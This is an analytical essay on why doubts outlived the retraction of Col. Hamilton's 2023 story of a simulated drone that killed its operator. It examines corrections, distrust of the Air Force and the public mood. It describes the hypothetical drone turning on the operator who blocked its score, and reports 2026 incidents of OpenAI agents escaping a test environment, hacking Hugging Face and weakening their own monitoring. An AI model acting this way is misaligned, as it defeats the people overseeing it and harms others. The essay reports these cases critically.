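Nobody seems to have measured how many people doubted the retraction, or for how long. The headlines, the official statements and some readers' reactions are public, but any account of how much each prolonged the suspicion is mostly inference.

### Headlines and corrections

Robinson and Bridgewater published the recap on 26 May, and few people noticed Hamilton's story for several days. According to Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force's 'rogue' AI*, social media users began posting screenshots on 31 May, and many of them left out that the drone had acted in a simulation. Vice and The War Zone then ran the story before the Air Force had confirmed or denied it.

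The figures for the story's spread are rough. Channel 4 reported tens of thousands of interactions with Vice's article, and Full Fact found that users had shared one tweet hundreds of times. There seem to be no comparable figures for the corrections, so Sandboxx's statement that people "largely ignored" them is plausible but unproven.

Newsrooms could not correct the copies of their stories that other people had posted. Reuters' *Simulation of AI drone killing its human operator was hypothetical* (2023) found Instagram posts that repeated the story after the Air Force had denied it, one with the comment "Literally, Skynet". Some showed Vice's article under its old headline, and Dillard found a screenshot of that headline in another post. Reader Supported News, a site that republishes articles, still has Davis's story under the headline that Insider dropped. That copy includes Stefanek's denial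 but not Hamilton's correction. The web address of Vice's corrected article still contains the words "goes rogue kills human operator", and The War Zone's has "went full terminator in air force test".

Some people did try to correct the story where it was spreading. Twitter users can write notes to correct other people's tweets, through a system first called Birdwatch. One user quoted Stefanek's denial in a note at 1:28 a.m. Washington time on 2 June, about half an hour after Vice had added it (archived note, Birdwatch 2023). It is unclear whether Twitter ever displayed the note. Tuquero fact-checked the Instagram video, which Meta had flagged, three days after it went up.

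Shanahan told DefenseScoop that retracting a story is "far, far harder" than publishing one. He gave the press some credit for correcting this one quickly but thought "the damage was done".

The speed of the denial may also have helped the suspicion last, because many people read the denial together with the story. In an early version of the Guardian's article, copied to an Italian mailing list, most of the text is about the drone's attack and the denial comes at the end. Davis called the test "disputed". Readers saw an officer describing a disturbing test and a press office denying it, as they would have if the story had been true.

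### The "plausible outcome"

Hamilton retracted his account of a test but still called a rogue drone a "plausible outcome". He could have said this without running a test, because researchers already knew that systems could exploit badly written scoring rules. But a suspicious reader could take it as a partial admission and wonder how he could be so sure without having seen it happen. Drum had found this part of the correction peculiar.

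In Forever Wars, Ackerman accepted that the test might not have happened, but he thought the warning mattered more than whether it had. He argued that if a machine can push the human out of the loop, the Pentagon's promise to keep a human there is "window dressing". He expected trouble from systems more like self-driving cars that brake when they change lanes than like Skynet.

Ackerman's argument was weaker when he treated the drone's tactics as revealing. He wrote that attacking the communication tower was good practice against air defences, and that any fighter pilot would recognise the instinct. But if the story was a thought experiment, a person chose those tactics. Hamilton was a fighter pilot, so it would not be surprising if the drone in his story used a fighter pilot's tactics.

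Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, also continued to draw lessons from the story. Its *US Air Force military simulation of AI operated drone* accepted that there had been no AI simulation, despite its title, but said the episode "nevertheless shows" the need for international law. It added that the scenario showed that machines don't "see" the world as people do. A thought experiment can expose a gap in a set of rules, but it cannot show how machines behave, because a person decides what the imagined machine does.

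The campaign did not claim a cover-up and had no need to, since it had other arguments for a treaty and, by its count, more than 90 countries already wanted a legal instrument. But people who saw campaigners and journalists drawing lessons from the story after Hamilton had withdrawn it may well have concluded that there was some truth to it.

### Distrust of the Air Force

The Air Force would have denied running a test if there had been none, and probably also if it had wanted to hide one. So how much the denial should change a reader's mind depends on how honest they already think the Air Force is.

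Suppose a reader first thinks there is a 30% chance that a real test took place. If the reader is sure that the Air Force would deny a test whether or not one happened, the denial leaves the figure at 30%. If the reader thinks there was a 50% chance that the Air Force would have admitted a real test, the denial lowers the figure to about 18%.

The fact checks could do little to persuade people who distrusted the Air Force, because they relied on the same official statements. Channel 4 said it had no access to internal documents or independent verification of every simulation, but it called Hamilton's withdrawal and the Air Force's denial together "strong evidence" that there had been no such test. Tuquero rated the claim false on much the same basis, while Reuters chose the milder "missing context". Their better argument was that the only source had withdrawn the story, but this would not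 persuade someone who thought the Air Force had forced him to.

Some writers openly discounted the denial. OutKick's *AI Military Drone 'Kills' Human Operator During Test, Signals Major Issue* reported it but said Hamilton's details were "way too specific" for him to have made them up. Gizmodo's *The Killer AI That Wasn't* called the details "decidedly fuzzy", which is fairer, since the details Hamilton gave were all about the plot.

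Gizmodo called the story false but suggested that the test might have happened and that the government might not want people to know. It described this as "frighteningly possible" but admitted there was no evidence for it. It also wrote that Hamilton had begun a "retraction tour" of several news outlets, although he seems to have made his correction only through the Society. One of the two interpretations in Improve the News went further and counted the retraction against the Air Force, which it said had "tried to blur the lines of the story".

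Shanahan recognised this reaction. "Some people just don't trust the United States military in AI," he told DefenseScoop, and Hamilton's story had confirmed their worst fears. After the retraction, they still thought that what Hamilton described could have happened.

He knew about this distrust from Project Maven, which he had helped to create. The Pentagon launched it in 2017 so that software could pick out objects and people in footage from surveillance aircraft. The following year, thousands of Google employees objected to their company's part in the project. Google decided not to renew its contract and said it would take no more contracts to develop weapons, according to Stratton and Kehrt. Scharre also mentioned Maven as an earlier controversy. But the employees knew the project existed, so the dispute does more to explain why people feared the Pentagon's plans for AI than why they thought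 it was lying about a test.

There are better precedents for the Air Force lying. The Wall Street Journal's *The Pentagon Disinformation That Fueled America's UFO Mythology* (2025) reported that in the 1980s an Air Force colonel gave doctored photographs of flying saucers to the owner of a bar near Area 51, a secret test site in Nevada. The Air Force was developing stealth fighters there and wanted anyone who glimpsed one to think of aliens. The retired colonel confessed to Pentagon investigators in 2023.

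The Journal also described a test that the Air Force had hidden from its own officers. In 1967 Robert Salas was on duty in a bunker in Montana when all ten nuclear missiles under his control stopped working, while guards above reported a glowing object. Investigators concluded that the Air Force had been testing the missiles' resistance to the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. Nobody had told Salas about the test, and he still believes that aliens were responsible. His superiors ordered him never to discuss the incident.

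In 2024 the Pentagon published a report that rejected claims of a secret alien programme. According to the Journal, the Pentagon left out facts that could have explained some of the rumours, partly to avoid embarrassment, and the Air Force had pushed for some of the omissions. A Pentagon spokeswoman said officials had left out the findings about faked programme documents because the investigation was unfinished, and that a second volume would include them.

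The Montana test is the closest of these to the cover-up claim, and it is a good reason to want a fuller account from the Air Force than a few sentences from a spokeswoman. But the investigators in that case had access to highly classified programmes, and the Journal reproduced Pentagon documents from the 1970s that described the pulse equipment. Nobody has produced anything similar for Hamilton's drone. The doctored photographs are an even poorer match because the sensational story in that case was a lie, which is just as consistent with Hamilton's story being invented.

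These revelations also came two years after Hamilton's talk, so they cannot explain why people doubted the Air Force in June 2023, though they may have given people a reason to keep doubting it. More disclosure might not have persuaded everyone. Several commenters under the Journal's article did not believe the new explanation, and one wrote, "And we're supposed to believe them this time, but not last time."

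### The mood of 2023

Hamilton's story spread during a series of public warnings about AI. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had published an open letter about "profound risks to society and humanity", which Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed. On 30 May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other laboratories signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The first screenshots of the recap that Sandboxx describes appeared online the next day.

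Journalists immediately connected Hamilton's story with the laboratories' warning. DroneDJ (2023) opened its article with the warning and continued, "And now, we are hearing about a test". In an article Navy Times carried, Stephen Losey and Colin Demarest noted that Hamilton's view of what was plausible coincided with the warnings. The BBC reminded readers that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, had told it that week that the military should not have AI powers at all.

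Scharre told DefenseScoop that a year earlier the story might have interested only "a few niche communities", and Probasco thought that public anxiety might have amplified the story. The recap had been online for days before it spread widely, which supports their view. But a popular account might simply have come across the recap on 31 May.

The story also resembled *The Terminator*, a film that almost everyone knew. The Royal Aeronautical Society encouraged the comparison with its heading about Skynet and a picture caption about whether a combat drone could "turn on its creators to accomplish its mission". Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* adapted a famous speech from the film for the line under its headline. The American military had already referred to the film itself. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then its second-highest officer, used the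 phrase "the Terminator Conundrum" for the question of what happens when a machine that can kill has AI.

All this does more to explain why so many people heard the story than why some rejected the retraction. Still, someone who already expected military AI to turn on its makers would probably have found Hamilton's first account easier to believe than his second.

### Old pages and new incidents

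Retellings of Hamilton's story from 2024 or later are hard to find, but several articles from 2023 remain online. In May 2026, TweakTown's article still had the headline *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise*. Its text says clearly that this was a simulation and quotes Stefanek's denial, but leaves out Hamilton's correction. OutKick's article also leaves out the correction. Task & Purpose includes both statements at the end. Stratton and Kehrt, writing later in 2023, put both immediately after the story, where readers were much less likely to miss them.

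Meanwhile, AI systems have caused real incidents. In the summer of 2026, two experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (Gordon, 2026) opens with that case. In October, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring.

Such incidents make it easier to believe that an AI system could act against the people supervising it, a warning Hamilton never withdrew. He did withdraw his claim that the Air Force had trained a drone in simulation and seen it attack its operator. What a private company's agents did in 2026 is not evidence that the Air Force had run such a simulation by May 2023.

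A drone has since killed people in the war in Ukraine without an operator's decision. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) reports that on 6 July 2026 a Russian drone flew to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, where its onboard AI chose to attack propane tanks. The drone missed, hit a wall and killed three people sheltering nearby. Investigators found no antenna in the wreckage. A Ukrainian air defence commander said that "in a few years" people would be living in a *Terminator* film. But this drone had not overruled an operator, because its makers had given it no link to one.

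Project Maven has also become a more serious reason for distrust. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, wrote that people blamed the Maven Smart System, an AI platform for finding targets, for mistakes in the American air war against Iran. On the first day, a strike on an elementary school killed 150 people, 120 of them children. According to the explanation Arquilla reports, the AI used data from before the school opened, and nobody checked it against recent satellite images. On his account, people approved the strike too readily, unlike the operator in Hamilton's story, whom the drone killed because he kept saying no.
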